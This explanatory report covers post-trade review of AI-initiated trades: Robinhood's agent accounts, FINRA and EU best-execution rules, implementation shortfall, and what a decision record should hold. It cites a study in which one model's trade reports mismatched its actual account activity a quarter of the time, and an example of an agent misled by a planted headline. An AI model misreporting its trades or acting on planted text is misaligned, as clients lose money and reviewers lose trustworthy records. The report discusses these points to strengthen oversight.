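# Post-trade review and random spot checks of AI-initiated trades

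## AI-initiated trades and where review after execution fits

Post-trade review checks, after a trade is executed, whether the trade and the decision behind it met the firm's tests. Brokers have long checked whether they got their clients a good price, and compliance staff have long read past orders for signs of manipulation. A newer kind of trade to review is the AI-initiated trade, in which an AI system chose what to buy or sell, how much, or when, whether or not a person approved it. In 2026, several American brokerages began letting ordinary customers hand an account to an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as placing orders, with little or no human input at each step.

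An AI system that initiates trades does so under a mandate, which sets out the account's objectives, permissions and risk limits in writing. Software can enforce part of the mandate before an order goes out, but someone has to check the rest afterwards. Nobody can read every trade, so reviewers do some of this work through spot checks, picking trades at random instead of waiting for an alert.

### One order from start to finish

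Robinhood, a US brokerage, lets customers connect AI agents to their accounts. One sample instruction in its *Agentic Trading overview* is to buy $100 of a stock, with the example ticker ROAR, every time its price drops by 2% or more in a day. Suppose a customer gives an agent that instruction.

The agent requests a quote from Robinhood's server, which returns the current price and the previous day's close. If ROAR closed at $50.00 and now trades at $48.90, it has fallen 2.2%, so the agent decides to buy. Much of what can go wrong in an AI-initiated trade goes wrong in this decision.

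The agent sends its decision to the broker as an order, which specifies the security, whether to buy or sell, the amount, and the price terms. At $48.90 a share, $100 buys about 2.04 shares of ROAR, so the agent has to check whether Robinhood trades ROAR in fractions of a share. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools for making that check, simulating an order and returning warnings, placing the order, looking up its status, and canceling it while it is still open.

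Before the order reaches the market, it must pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that can block it. A typical control compares the order with a number or list recorded beforehand, such as the cash in the account, a maximum order size, or the products the account may trade. Warnings from a simulated order are weaker because they don't by themselves stop the agent from going ahead.

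Execution happens when the order is matched with a counterparty and becomes a trade at a definite price. Settlement, the exchange of the buyer's money for the seller's shares, normally follows one business day later for US stocks.

Post-trade review can begin at any point after execution. The reviewer uses the decision record (the stored inputs, instructions, model version, outputs, approvals and order identifiers needed to reconstruct the decision) to judge whether the agent should have bought the 2.04 shares. A reviewed trade that fails any of the review's tests is called an exception, because in markets "failed trade" already means a trade that did not settle.

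### Who made the decision

Many trades involve a computer without being AI-initiated. A portfolio manager who wants 50,000 shares by the end of the day will often pass the order to an execution algorithm, which splits it into hundreds of small pieces to avoid pushing the price up. The algorithm chooses when to send each piece, but the manager chose the stock, the amount and the day. The "when" in the definition of an AI-initiated trade refers to the choice of day, not the timing of each piece. A reviewer of such an order mostly wants to know whether the algorithm got a good price.

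Trades that an AI system recommends count as AI-initiated, even if a person accepts or rejects each one. This classification is right because someone who approves forty proposals in a morning may not have examined any of them. Their approval is weak evidence that they assessed a trade, since it shows only that the trade was displayed to them.

An AI agent can also decide on a trade and send the order itself. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerages, calls these systems "trade execution agents", but Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes them as generating trading strategies as well as executing transactions. The term is misleading because they have little in common with an execution algorithm beyond the name.

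One product can cover most of this range, and the customer's wording decides where a given trade falls. One of Robinhood's sample instructions asks the agent to describe the risks in a portfolio, which leads to no trade. Another tells it to rebalance to 20% of one stock and 80% of another, so the customer picks the mix and the agent works out the trades. A third has the agent read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, which leaves the choice of companies to the agent. The ROAR instruction is a borderline case because the customer fixed the stock and the sum and left only the timing open, but the resulting trade is still AI-initiated. A reviewer therefore has to establish how much the AI system decided for each trade, because the product's name doesn't show this.

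### Robinhood's Agentic Trading

Robinhood launched Agentic Trading on 27 May 2026 (Robinhood, 2026). At launch, the customer connected an agent from another company, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI agents use outside apps and services. The customer then opened and funded a separate account. The agent can read the positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the separate one. Robinhood notifies the customer after every trade and shows a live feed of activity, and the customer can disconnect the agent with one tap.

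The first version handled only stocks, but options and crypto followed within months. In September Robinhood added agents that run inside its own app. According to their product page, *Put institutional power to work*, approval of each trade is on by default. Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for outside agents when the comparison site Finder reviewed the product that autumn, and a customer can in any case tell the agent to trade without asking.

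Customers have adopted agent accounts quickly, but the sums are small. The Information reported more than 70,000 accounts by early July, with customers mostly experimenting. Some used the agents for research and placed few trades, while others ran several agents against each other to see which did best. By the September launch event, about 200,000 customers had opened accounts and their agents had traded more than $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 per customer, according to Finder. In late October, Robinhood put the assets in these accounts at over $250 million, on the order of $1,000 per account, according to 金融界's transcript of its earnings call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

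The separate account limits how much the agent can lose and is in place before any trade happens. If the customer has turned on approval, a person reviews each order before it executes. The notification comes after execution, so it in effect prompts the customer to do a post-trade review of one trade, on a phone and probably while doing something else.

The disconnect button only stops new instructions. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, disabling the in-app agent does not cancel or reverse any order that Robinhood has already received. These terms are for employees who tested the agent before release, and the public terms may differ.

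Other platforms put the human check elsewhere. According to Miczulski's comparison in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, the brokerage Public requires the customer to approve an agent before it goes live, the crypto exchange Coinbase relies on user-set limits on trade size and spending, and SoFi's Composer follows rules that the customer writes and can test on past data. Approving a strategy once is a much weaker check than approving every order. Only a review of the trades can show whether the agent followed the strategy after it was approved.

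### Who answers for the agent's trades

Robinhood writes in the disclosures to its launch announcement that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents". The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders and is responsible for making sure that the agent works as intended. The contract also makes the customer responsible for reviewing account activity, and therefore for post-trade review.

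Yet in the same announcement Robinhood tells customers that if a trade looks off, its support staff can see what the customer asked the agent to do, compare that with what it did, and help settle the dispute. That comparison is the core of a post-trade review. Robinhood offers it when somebody complains, and undertakes no regular review of trades that nobody has complained about. (It is also not obvious how support staff would see a request that the customer typed into another company's chat program. The agent's calls to Robinhood's server are certainly visible to Robinhood; the conversation that led to them may not be.)

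The disclaimer drew attention in Congress. On 23 June, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets. They asked thirteen questions and requested written answers by 31 July (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026).

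The sixth question matters most for review. In it, the members ask whether a customer's choice to use a third-party agent changes, limits or removes any of the broker's existing obligations, including supervision, record-keeping and best execution (the duty to seek the most favourable result reasonably available for a client's order). Other questions concern AI developers' liability, when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether agents with similar training might all trade the same way at once. The members also ask whether the SEC has assessed the risk of agents acting on invented or outdated information, or on text that an attacker planted for them to read.

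They ask in the fifth question whether the SEC has required or recommended particular guardrails. Most of their examples apply before a trade: limits on funding, positions and order size, approval procedures, and restrictions on access to customer data. Only transaction logs and dispute processes help afterwards. They never ask directly whether anyone examines a sample of executed trades, though a full answer on supervision would have to address this.

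*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) reports that no public reply had appeared by 13 August, two weeks past the deadline. This is a personal blog, so it is weak evidence that there was no public reply. The post also points out that agencies often answer members of the minority party late, privately or never.

The closest statement to an SEC position predates the letter. Atkins (2026) said in May, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models firms use. The chairman was speaking for himself, not the Commission.

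The elmerdata.ai post identifies the gap in this principle. The principle covers a brokerage that builds and ships an agent, but it does not obviously cover an arrangement in which the brokerage supplies the account, another company supplies the model, and the customer connects the two, because all three could deny having deployed anything. That seems right for the May version of Agentic Trading, but less so for the in-app agents, to which Robinhood attaches the same disclaimer. Under the employee-testing terms, an outside company runs the model, but Robinhood operates the tools and interface around it and logs every prompt, output and action for purposes that include compliance monitoring. A firm in that position would struggle to argue that the tool is somebody else's, and it would already hold most of what a reviewer needs.

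### What review after execution can and cannot do

The first reason to review trades afterwards is that some errors break no automatic limit. In the ROAR instruction, "every time" might mean once on any day when the price is down 2%, or each time the agent looks and finds the price still down. Robinhood's testing terms allow automated tasks to run as often as once a minute. On the second reading, an agent that looks every minute while the price stays low for an hour buys sixty times and spends $6,000. Every order passes because it is for $100, the customer named the stock, and the account has the cash. If the customer meant once a day, fifty-nine of the sixty orders are exceptions.

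A cap on daily purchases would have caught this, and someone will add one after the first such incident. But a control can only test for problems that its designer anticipated and could express as a rule. It is hard to write a rule that would block an agent told to find little-known companies from buying a household name, or block a purchase based on a news report that the model misread. A person who reads the instruction next to the trade may notice either problem immediately.

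Reviewing a random sample of trades can also show how often errors occur. The population is the full set of trades from which the reviewer draws the sample and to which the result applies. The exception rate is the share of those trades that would be exceptions if every one were reviewed correctly. Alerts and complaints cannot provide this rate because they bring up only trades that somebody already had a reason to look at. A month without complaints could mean that the exception rate is low or that customers are not paying attention. A random sample can also include trades that raised no alert or complaint.

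Deterrence is the least certain of the benefits. Any deterrent effect of spot checks would be on people, such as the manager who approves recommendations unread, the engineer who loosens an instruction without telling anyone, or the vendor who swaps in a new model version. They have more reason to be careful if any trade might be reviewed and they cannot predict which. It would be unwise to count on the prospect of review to make the software itself more careful.

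A hypothetical firm runs its own AI agent on its clients' accounts, so it clearly deployed the tool. The agent makes 20,000 AI-initiated trades a month. Of these, 19,000 are routine, 900 come close to a risk limit, and 100 are exceptional in size or product. Each group is a stratum, a part of the population that the firm can sample at a separate rate. A small team could review all 100 exceptional trades but not the 19,000 routine ones, so for those the firm has to rely on its pre-trade controls and a sample.

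None of this protects the firm against a loss that has already happened. Its agent makes about 950 trades a day, based on about 21 trading days in a month. If a fault appears on a Monday morning and spoils one trade in a hundred, nearly 50 of the agent's roughly 4,800 trades will be bad by the time reviewers draw their sample after Friday's close. Those trades bind the firm's clients, and most have settled. Selling what the agent should not have bought is a new trade at a new price, which may be worse. The firm can compensate the clients and fix the fault before the following Monday. To reduce future losses, it can review sooner or add a pre-trade control based on what it found.

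## What best-execution review offers as a model

A firm can model its review of an AI agent's trades on the checks US brokers already do for best execution, in which they compare groups of executed orders with what other markets offered. In Regulatory Notice 26-15, FINRA (2026) dates its best-execution rule and the rule's predecessors to 1968, so firms have had decades to practise. Much of the procedure suits AI-initiated trades, but its central test doesn't, because a broker can pass it by carrying out a terrible order well.

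### What Rule 5310 requires

FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security, and to trade there so that the customer's price is as favourable as possible under prevailing market conditions. A market can be an exchange, a private trading system or another dealer. To judge a broker's diligence, FINRA considers the character of the market (its prices, volatility and liquidity), the size and type of the trade, how many markets the broker checked, whether the broker could reach a quoted price, and the terms of the customer's order.

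This is a standard of conduct, so a bad outcome does not by itself breach it. If a broker buys ROAR at $48.90 for the customer in the earlier example and the price drops to $48.60 two minutes later, the broker has done nothing wrong. But if another exchange was offering the shares at $48.85 when the order arrived and the broker never checked it, the broker may have breached the standard, even though the customer lost only ten cents on 2.04 shares. The same oversight on a million such orders would cost customers about $100,000.

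If a customer, unprompted, tells the broker to send an order to a particular market, the broker does not have to judge that choice, but it must still process the order promptly and according to its terms. The rule does not exempt an order just because a customer's AI agent sent it. This suggests an answer to at least part of what the House Democrats asked the SEC about third-party agents.

A broker cannot pass its best-execution duty to anyone else. It may rely on a review by the firm that executes its orders, but only if that firm fully discloses the statistical results and the reasoning, and the broker periodically examines the review's method and results. A brokerage that buys an AI model from a vendor could reasonably hold the vendor's test reports to the same standard.

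### Reviewing each order or reviewing in groups

A broker can assess the execution of every order separately, which FINRA calls order-by-order review. A broker that doesn't do this must conduct "regular and rigorous" reviews at least once a quarter, and more often if its business requires it.

For a regular and rigorous review, the broker sorts its orders by security and then by type. A market order is an instruction to trade now at the available price, while a limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept. A dealer might fill market orders quickly and well but leave limit orders waiting until the price has moved away, and an average over both types could hide the problem.

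The broker then compares the executions it is getting with those it could get elsewhere, including from markets where it sends no orders. Suppose it sends all its small market orders in ROAR to one dealer, whose fills beat the best quote by an average of 0.4 cents a share. A rival dealer's fills on similar orders beat the quote by 0.9 cents. Over two million shares a quarter, the difference comes to $10,000. The broker must change its routing or justify keeping it. The rival could be slow, for example, or turn orders away on busy days, and either reason might be enough.

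FINRA's supplementary material to the rule, in paragraph .09, lists eight factors for this comparison:

- price improvement, meaning how far customers' prices beat the best quotes at the time the market received the order
- price disimprovement, meaning how far they fell short of those quotes
- the likelihood that limit orders execute
- the speed of execution
- the size of execution
- transaction costs
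- customers' needs and expectations
- the existence of internalization or payment for order flow

A broker may fill an order from its own inventory (internalization) or take money from a dealer for sending it customers' orders (payment for order flow). FINRA does not let a broker count either inducement in a market's favour, so a reviewer should treat them as reasons why the broker might have chosen badly. The other factors can conflict, and the rule gives them no weights. A market with slightly worse prices and far fewer unfilled limit orders may suit some customers better, and the broker has to be able to defend that judgement.

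Some orders need more than periodic review. FINRA's guidance has long required order-by-order review of internalized orders, because the broker is then the customer's counterparty and gains from giving a worse price. FINRA also warns that regular and rigorous review may not be enough for larger orders. For the same reasons, a firm should individually review AI-initiated trades where it has a conflict of interest or where one mistake would be expensive.

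### The price to compare with

For US stocks, brokers usually compare their executions with the national best bid and offer (NBBO), the highest public bid and lowest public offer for a stock across the exchanges. The NBBO leaves out quotes for less than a round lot, typically 100 shares.

James Angel (2026), in *Modernizing FINRA's Best Execution Guidance*, a comment letter on the notice, calls the NBBO a flawed benchmark for this reason. Angel, who teaches finance at Georgetown University, gives an example in which sellers offer 10 shares at $10.00, 100 at $10.01, 500 at $10.02 and 10,000 at $10.03. The national best offer is $10.01, because the ten cheapest shares don't make a round lot. But a buyer who wants five shares can get them for $10.00 each, while one who wants 1,000 must buy at all four prices and pays $10.0227 on average. Angel would use these prices, which depend on the size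 of the order, as the benchmark.

The choice of benchmark can change whether a trade looks good or bad. A broker that pays $10.005 a share for five shares appears to beat the national best offer by half a cent, although the customer could have paid $10.00. A broker that buys 1,000 shares at an average of $10.02 appears to have done a cent worse than the market, although it beat the displayed prices for an order of that size. According to Angel, nearly half of all trades on US exchanges are odd lots, which are trades smaller than a round lot. Agents with about $1,000 to invest will place many of them, so reviewers of their trades should be careful with claims of price improvement.

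Some markets have no consolidated quote for a reviewer to use. *Comment on Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026), by Douro Labs and Securitize, describes this problem for tokenized stocks, whose ownership records sit wholly or partly on a blockchain. Some venues for these stocks trade through weekends and holidays, when nobody publishes an NBBO. Others set the price by a formula that depends on the size of the order and how much the venue has available, so there is no single quoted price beforehand. The two companies are asking for guidance that would suit their own business, but the difficulty they describe is real. When an AI agent trades on a weekend, its reviewer has much less to compare the trade against.

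### The EU's thresholds

EU rules are more explicit about what a firm has to measure. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2026), now numbered 2026/825, covers investment firms that execute orders for clients. It came into force on 12 August 2026 and applies from 12 February 2028, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

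A firm first needs complete and accurate reference data on the prices at which instruments of that kind traded, including at least those from the most liquid venues. If a consolidated tape exists, the firm may take the prices from this single feed, which combines trades from many venues.

Article 9 requires the firm to sort the instruments it trades into classes. The firm must split a class further if many orders in it trade by different methods, or if the class is too broad for effective monitoring. As with FINRA's sorting by order type, the Commission's reasoning is that good results for one kind of instrument can hide poor results for another in a mixed class.

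Under Article 7, the firm tests a representative sample from each class against thresholds it set in advance. It must set an accepted deviation from the reference price, as well as the minimum percentage of traded volume and the minimum number of orders that have to meet the reference values.

Suppose a firm samples 200 orders in the shares of large companies. It tolerates a deviation of three basis points (0.03%) and wants at least 180 orders and 90% of the volume to fall within that tolerance. The reviewer finds that 188 orders do, which meets the first target. But the other twelve are big orders that make up 15% of the volume, so only 85% is within tolerance and the firm misses the second target. If it had only counted orders, it would not have noticed that it was executing its largest orders badly.

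Each firm picks its own thresholds, so a firm could set them so wide that nothing ever fails. The Commission expects firms to reassess whether their thresholds are still relevant, but sets no minimum values and does not say how large a representative sample must be. A supervisor would therefore want to see the reasons for each threshold as well as the results.

Article 8 requires the firm to assess its whole execution policy at least once a year. (Angel points out that the US rule for municipal bonds also sets a yearly minimum, while FINRA's minimum is quarterly.) The firm must also reassess the policy whenever monitoring shows non-compliance or a material change affects its ability to get clients the best result. It must consider fees, new and defunct venues, and market developments such as a loss of liquidity. If it uses only one venue, it must compare that venue with the alternatives.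 It must then correct any deficiencies as soon as possible, within a reasonable period that depends on how serious they are.

For AI systems, a review prompted by a change matters more than the yearly one. A vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and a firm that waited for its next scheduled review might let the new version trade for months before examining it.

### What the whole trade cost

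A comparison with quotes starts when the order reaches a market, but the client's costs start earlier, when the investor decides to trade. In 1988 the finance scholar André Perold proposed implementation shortfall, a measure that covers the whole interval. It is the difference between the result of the real purchase and that of an imaginary one made in full, with no trading costs, at the price when the investor decided.

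Suppose an investor decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is $50.00. By the time the order reaches the broker, the price is $50.05. The broker buys 8,000 shares at an average of $50.12. The other 2,000 remain unfilled when the stock closes at $50.40. Fees come to $80.

The imaginary purchase has gained 40 cents on each of 10,000 shares by the close, or $4,000. The real one has gained 28 cents on each of 8,000 shares, which is $2,240, or $2,160 after fees. The shortfall is therefore $1,840. As a share of the $500,000 that the investor meant to spend, that is 36.8 basis points. It splits into four parts:

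| Part | Calculation | Cost | Basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8,000 × ($50.05 − $50.00) | $400 | 8.0 |
| Trading | 8,000 × ($50.12 − $50.05) | $560 | 11.2 |
| Missed shares | 2,000 × ($50.40 − $50.00) | $800 | 16.0 |
| Fees | | $80 | 1.6 |
| Total | | $1,840 | 36.8 |

Some analysts charge the delay to all 10,000 shares, which raises the delay cost to $500 and lowers the cost of the missed shares to $700. The total is the same, but a reviewer comparing figures from two systems needs to know which method each uses.

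The missed shares are the largest item, and a reviewer who looked only at completed trades would not see them. The delay is also easy to overlook because it arose before the broker had the order. With an AI-initiated trade, the delay might be the time a model takes to process its inputs, or the time a recommendation waits on somebody's phone for approval. If the delay in this example came from waiting for approval, the five-cent price move made that approval cost $400. A firm may well decide that the safeguard is worth the money, but it should know how much it is spending.

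Angel argues that clients care about the total cost of execution, including the effect of their own order on the price and the cost of other traders learning about it. Implementation shortfall comes closer to that total than a comparison with the NBBO. But it is noisy for a single trade, because the $800 depends entirely on where the stock happened to close. Reviewers have to average it over many comparable trades to learn much from it.

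The shortfall also cannot show whether the investor should have bought. If the stock in the example closes at $49.00 instead, the imaginary purchase loses $10,000 and the real one loses $9,040, including fees, so the shortfall is minus $960. By this measure, the real execution was better than the imaginary one, because the broker failed to buy 2,000 shares that then fell. The client still lost money on a purchase that may have been a mistake from the start.

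### Where firms' own reviews fail

FINRA's *Customer Order Handling*, part of its 2026 report on examination findings, describes the usual failures. Some firms conduct no periodic reviews. Others leave out some of the factors in paragraph .09 or skip whole types of order. Some never compare their results with those of competing markets, while others find a difference but neither change their routing nor justify keeping it. FINRA has also found firms using routing logic that was not based on execution quality. Some have no written procedures for securities with few quotes, where a good price is hardest to establish.

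These lapses can lead to enforcement. In 2024 FINRA brought a case against Interactive Brokers, a large online brokerage, over inadequate reviews.

In most of the best-execution review failures, the firm left something out of the review or produced a report and did nothing with it. Very few involve difficult statistics. Both mistakes are just as likely in a review of AI-initiated trades. Instead of skipping an order type, the firm might leave out trades that the agent makes overnight, or trades in a product that the firm added after writing the review procedure.

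FINRA also reports that better firms set up committees that meet at least quarterly to review the results and decide whether to change the routing. Some review monthly if their business warrants it. These firms keep evidence of their analysis so they can explain it later. They also use exception reports, which list orders that crossed an automatic threshold, and regularly check whether the thresholds still reflect current standards. An order on such a list is a candidate for review, not yet an exception in the sense that applies to AI-initiated trades.

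### Whether a router can review its own orders

Most brokers use a smart order router, software that takes a fraction of a second to compare markets and pick where to send each order. If the router weighs the best-execution factors every time, brokers might argue that they have reviewed every order.

FINRA raised this possibility in Notice 26-15, dated 24 July 2026 (law firm WilmerHale, *FINRA Requests Industry Input on the Future of Best Execution*, 2026). It asked whether a router with built-in best-execution logic should count as order-by-order review and, if so, under what conditions. It also asked whether to require periodic review of aggregate results, either in addition to order-by-order review or instead of it. The comment period closed on 25 September, and FINRA's page for the notice lists 392 comments.

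The answer matters most to firms that internalize orders, since they are the ones FINRA's guidance holds to order-by-order review. The law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2026) describes acceptance of the router as a potentially significant shift for them. If the router were accepted, a firm could meet this stricter standard with software it already runs.

There is a reasonable case for accepting it, because a router applies the same criteria to every order, using prices from the moment of the decision, and no human team could keep up with it. SIFMA, the trade association for brokers, investment banks and asset managers, makes a related argument in a letter to the SEC, *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). The SEC has proposed to repeal the trade-through rule, which generally stops a market from executing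 an order at a worse price than the best protected quote on another exchange. Brokers could then disconnect from exchanges they consider slow, expensive or unreliable, and would sometimes miss a better displayed price. SIFMA wants regulators to judge those executions by the firm's documented policy for choosing markets, not case by case. Otherwise, it says, firms would have to defend individual trades in hindsight, including against quotes they could not practically have reached.

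SIFMA has a financial interest in this approach because its members would save money, but it is right that a displayed price is a poor test if nobody could trade at it. SIFMA also accepts that firms would still need governance and periodic review, and says it does not want permission to ignore better prices. Its argument supports judging a sound policy as a whole, but gives much less support to letting the software that applies the policy also certify the results.

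The main objection to relying on the router's built-in check is that the router's own logic is under review. If a programmer leaves a market out of the router's list, the router will not send orders there, and its check will not detect that the market had better prices. FINRA's finding about routing logic shows that this is plausible. Timing is also a problem, because the router chooses a market using expected prices and fills, but execution quality depends on what happens after the order is sent.

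Angel does not address the router question, but says in the letter that it is trivial for a computer to work out what an order of a given size would cost at the displayed prices. If so, a separate program could check every order after execution, which would weaken the old reason for settling for quarterly samples, that nobody had time to examine each order. The program would need its own data and list of markets, because a copy of the router's logic would repeat the router's mistakes.

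The EU in effect separates the use of an automatic router from the review of its results. The European Commission requires a firm that uses one to describe the router's main characteristics and how it takes the firm's criteria into account. Article 7 still requires the firm to monitor executed orders. FINRA would do well to take the same approach by accepting the router as a way of seeking best execution and requiring a separate check of the results.

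The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Before placing an order, an agent can compare its proposal with the mandate and write a paragraph on why the trade complies. This takes little effort and may catch some errors. But an agent that misread a news report will probably repeat the misreading in its explanation, so the explanation cannot replace post-trade review. In the notice, FINRA asks about AI only in handling, routing and executing orders, not whether an AI system should have decided on the trade.

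### What carries over to AI decisions

The use of comparison groups carries over most directly to reviewing AI-initiated trades. Suppose the hypothetical firm with 20,000 trades a month reviews 1,000 of them and finds 21 exceptions, a tolerable-looking rate of 2.1%. It then groups the trades by task and finds 9 exceptions among 900 portfolio-rebalancing trades (1%) and 12 among 100 trades that the agent based on news (12%). The agent does fairly well at rebalancing but probably should not trade on news unsupervised, though how far to trust the 12% figure depends on the statistical uncertainty in a sample of 100 trades. Model version, product and order size would also be sensible ways to group trades.

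The firm should also set its thresholds in writing before anyone sees the results. If it decides in January that no task may exceed 3%, nobody can argue in April that 12% is normal for news-based trades. The threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, as it is under the EU rules, but the firm will at least have to explain any change.

The obligation to change something or justify not doing so may be the most useful part of the best-execution model. For AI-initiated trades, the change could be a narrower mandate, a new pre-trade control, a return to the previous model version, or human approval for that task. If the firm leaves the agent unchanged, someone has to sign a written reason. Without this step, the review can become a monthly report that nobody acts on.

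Reviewers should also separate the client's choices from the system's. Under Article 5 of the European Commission's regulation, a client's specific instruction relieves the firm of its best-execution duty only for the part of the order that the instruction covers. If the client names the exchange, the firm is still responsible for everything else. Likewise, a customer who tells an agent to buy $100 of ROAR has chosen the stock and the amount, so the reviewer should check whether the agent bought it at the right times, not whether ROAR was a good investment.

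The benchmark used in best-execution review does not work for an AI agent's decision to trade. A best-execution reviewer takes the order as given and looks at how else the broker could have filled it, which market data often show. No such data identify the best decision the agent could have made. It could have bought any of thousands of stocks, or nothing, and most of those choices might have been within its mandate. Judging the decision by later prices would penalise sound decisions that were unlucky and excuse breaches that happened to make money. The reviewer has to compare the decision with the mandate and with what the agent could have known at the time, which is a different test from any in Rule 5310.

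The misread ROAR instruction, which led to sixty orders instead of one, shows how little the two tests overlap. If the broker had filled all sixty immediately, at the best price on any market and with no fees, they would all have passed a best-execution review, even though fifty-nine of them should not have been placed.

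## The record a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to compare the agent's decision with the mandate and the information available to the agent when it decided. By the time of the review, the client may have tightened a limit and a news site may have rewritten its article. The firm has to save a decision record at the time of each trade because it won't be able to rebuild most of the record later.

### What goes into the record

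Suppose the hypothetical firm's agent buys 40 shares of ROAR on 10 November 2026 after reading a news article. The table shows a complete record of that decision and the question a reviewer would answer with each field.

| Field | Question | Entry for this trade |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate version | What was the agent allowed to do? | Version 7, in force since 1 October: US-listed stocks only; no stock above 5% of the account; no order above $5,000; a person approves every news-based purchase |
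| Account state | What did the client own? | 10:02:05: $100,000 in total, including $12,400 in cash and 60 ROAR shares |
| Market data | What prices did the agent have, and from when? | 10:02:09: ROAR bid $48.88, offer $48.90 |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | What had the agent been told, and what had it read? | Full prompt; article on a ROAR supply contract, published 09:41, retrieved 10:01:50, complete copy; no notes from earlier sessions |
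| Tool calls | What did the agent look up or do? | News search, account lookup, quote, simulated order (no warnings), each with inputs and results |
| Model version and settings | Which system decided? | Vendor's exact version identifier; sampling settings as sent |
| Proposed order | What did the agent want to do, and what reason did it give? | Buy 40 ROAR at no more than $48.95. "The contract should raise revenue, and the holding stays below 5%." |
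| Control results | Which automatic checks ran, and on what numbers? | Order $1,958 against $5,000: pass. Holding afterwards $4,895, or 4.9%, against 5%: pass |
| Human approval | Who approved the order, and what did they see? | Approver 3 opened the request at 10:04:18 and approved at 10:04:30; copy of the screen |
| Order and execution identifiers | Which trade came of it? | Order A-2217; execution E-90514, 40 shares at $48.93, 10:04:33 |

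The mandate's version number is easy to leave out. If the client lowers the single-stock limit to 4% on 12 November, a reviewer who checks this trade against the current mandate a week later will wrongly mark it as a breach.

The record should include a complete copy of the article, with its publication and retrieval times. The publication time shows whether the agent acted on old news, and the retrieval time shows whether it had the article before it decided. A link is a poor substitute for the copy because the page can change. Both approval times are also useful, because the word "approved" alone doesn't show how long the approver took. Twelve seconds is enough to read the order but probably not the article.

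Many agents also save notes and read them in later sessions, so the record should include these notes along with the retrieved documents. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, gives an invented example. On day 1 an agent reads an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", and stores the belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. It buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and orders 1,000 more on day 5 because of that belief. A reviewer who has only the news and prices from day 5 can't tell where the belief came from. With a log of the agent's memory, the reviewer can trace the belief to the headline and discover that the original news feed never carried that headline.

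Published research gives firms few complete examples to copy. Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in the studies they surveyed: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from each order to the intent behind it, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. No study recorded more than three. The count is rough because one person coded the studies, often from summaries. It also covers research systems, and some firms may keep better records than academics do.

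### Matching the log with the broker's records

A decision log can look complete and still be missing trades. Reviewers who sample from the log can't pick a trade that isn't in it, however large the sample. To find missing trades, the firm has to reconcile the log with the broker's own list of executions in both directions, checking that every execution has a log entry and that every logged trade matches an execution.

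The firm starts from the broker's list, looks for the decision record behind every trade, and checks that the security, direction, quantity and price agree. An order can fill in several pieces, so the firm adds these up before comparing. Suppose the broker lists 20,000 trades for the month and 60 of them, or 0.3%, have no decision record. Those 60 are unlikely to be a random sample. If the logging software was down for one night, they could be every trade the agent made that night.

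The firm traces every proposed order in the log to its execution, rejection or cancellation. A mismatch often means that the agent has the wrong figure for the client's holdings. In Ren and colleagues' Nvidia example, the broker fills only 800 of the 1,000 shares ordered on day 5. The agent counts 3,000 shares in the account, but the broker's statement shows 2,800, and the agent may base the size of its next trade on the wrong number.

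The firm can also check holdings against the broker's statement. The client had 60 ROAR shares before the trade and should have 100 after it. If the statement shows 120, and there has been no share split or transfer, a trade is missing from the records.

After reconciling, the firm should draw its samples from the broker's list, not from its own log. A sampled trade with no decision record should count as an exception, since nobody can show that it was within the mandate. Sampling from the broker's list only works if the firm can tell which trades the AI system initiated, which is much easier if the system has its own account or login.

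According to the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC (2024), JPMorgan failed to feed billions of order messages from one US exchange into its surveillance systems between 2014 and 2021. The bank said most of the messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange. JPMorgan reconciled some of its surveillance data every quarter, but it left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges because it assumed they were a "golden source" and needed no testing. It discovered the gaps in 2021 while connecting a new exchange.

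The CFTC fined JPMorgan $200 million for failure to supervise, and let the bank offset up to $100 million of it with payments to other regulators. The OCC (2024), which supervises national banks, had already fined the bank $250 million after finding billions of unmonitored instances of trading on at least 30 venues worldwide. The Federal Reserve added $98.2 million, according to a footnote published by the CFTC. With the full offset, the three penalties total $448.2 million. The OCC ended its order against the bank on 30 March 2026 without giving a reason, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026).

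An exchange's data may well be accurate when it leaves the exchange, but the bank's assumption overlooked that some of it might not arrive. A firm could easily make the same mistake with an AI agent by trusting the vendor's activity feed just because the vendor runs the agent.

Building the log from the agent's own reports of its trades would be worse still. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models simulated accounts to trade ten Chinese stocks at live prices from March to June 2026. They compared each model's reports with its orders, the responses to them and the change in its holdings. Qwen3 235B filed a valid report every time it traded, but 25% of those reports did not match what had happened in the account. The researchers found no such mismatch for DeepSeek V3.1, so reliability varies a lot between models.

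### Running the decision again

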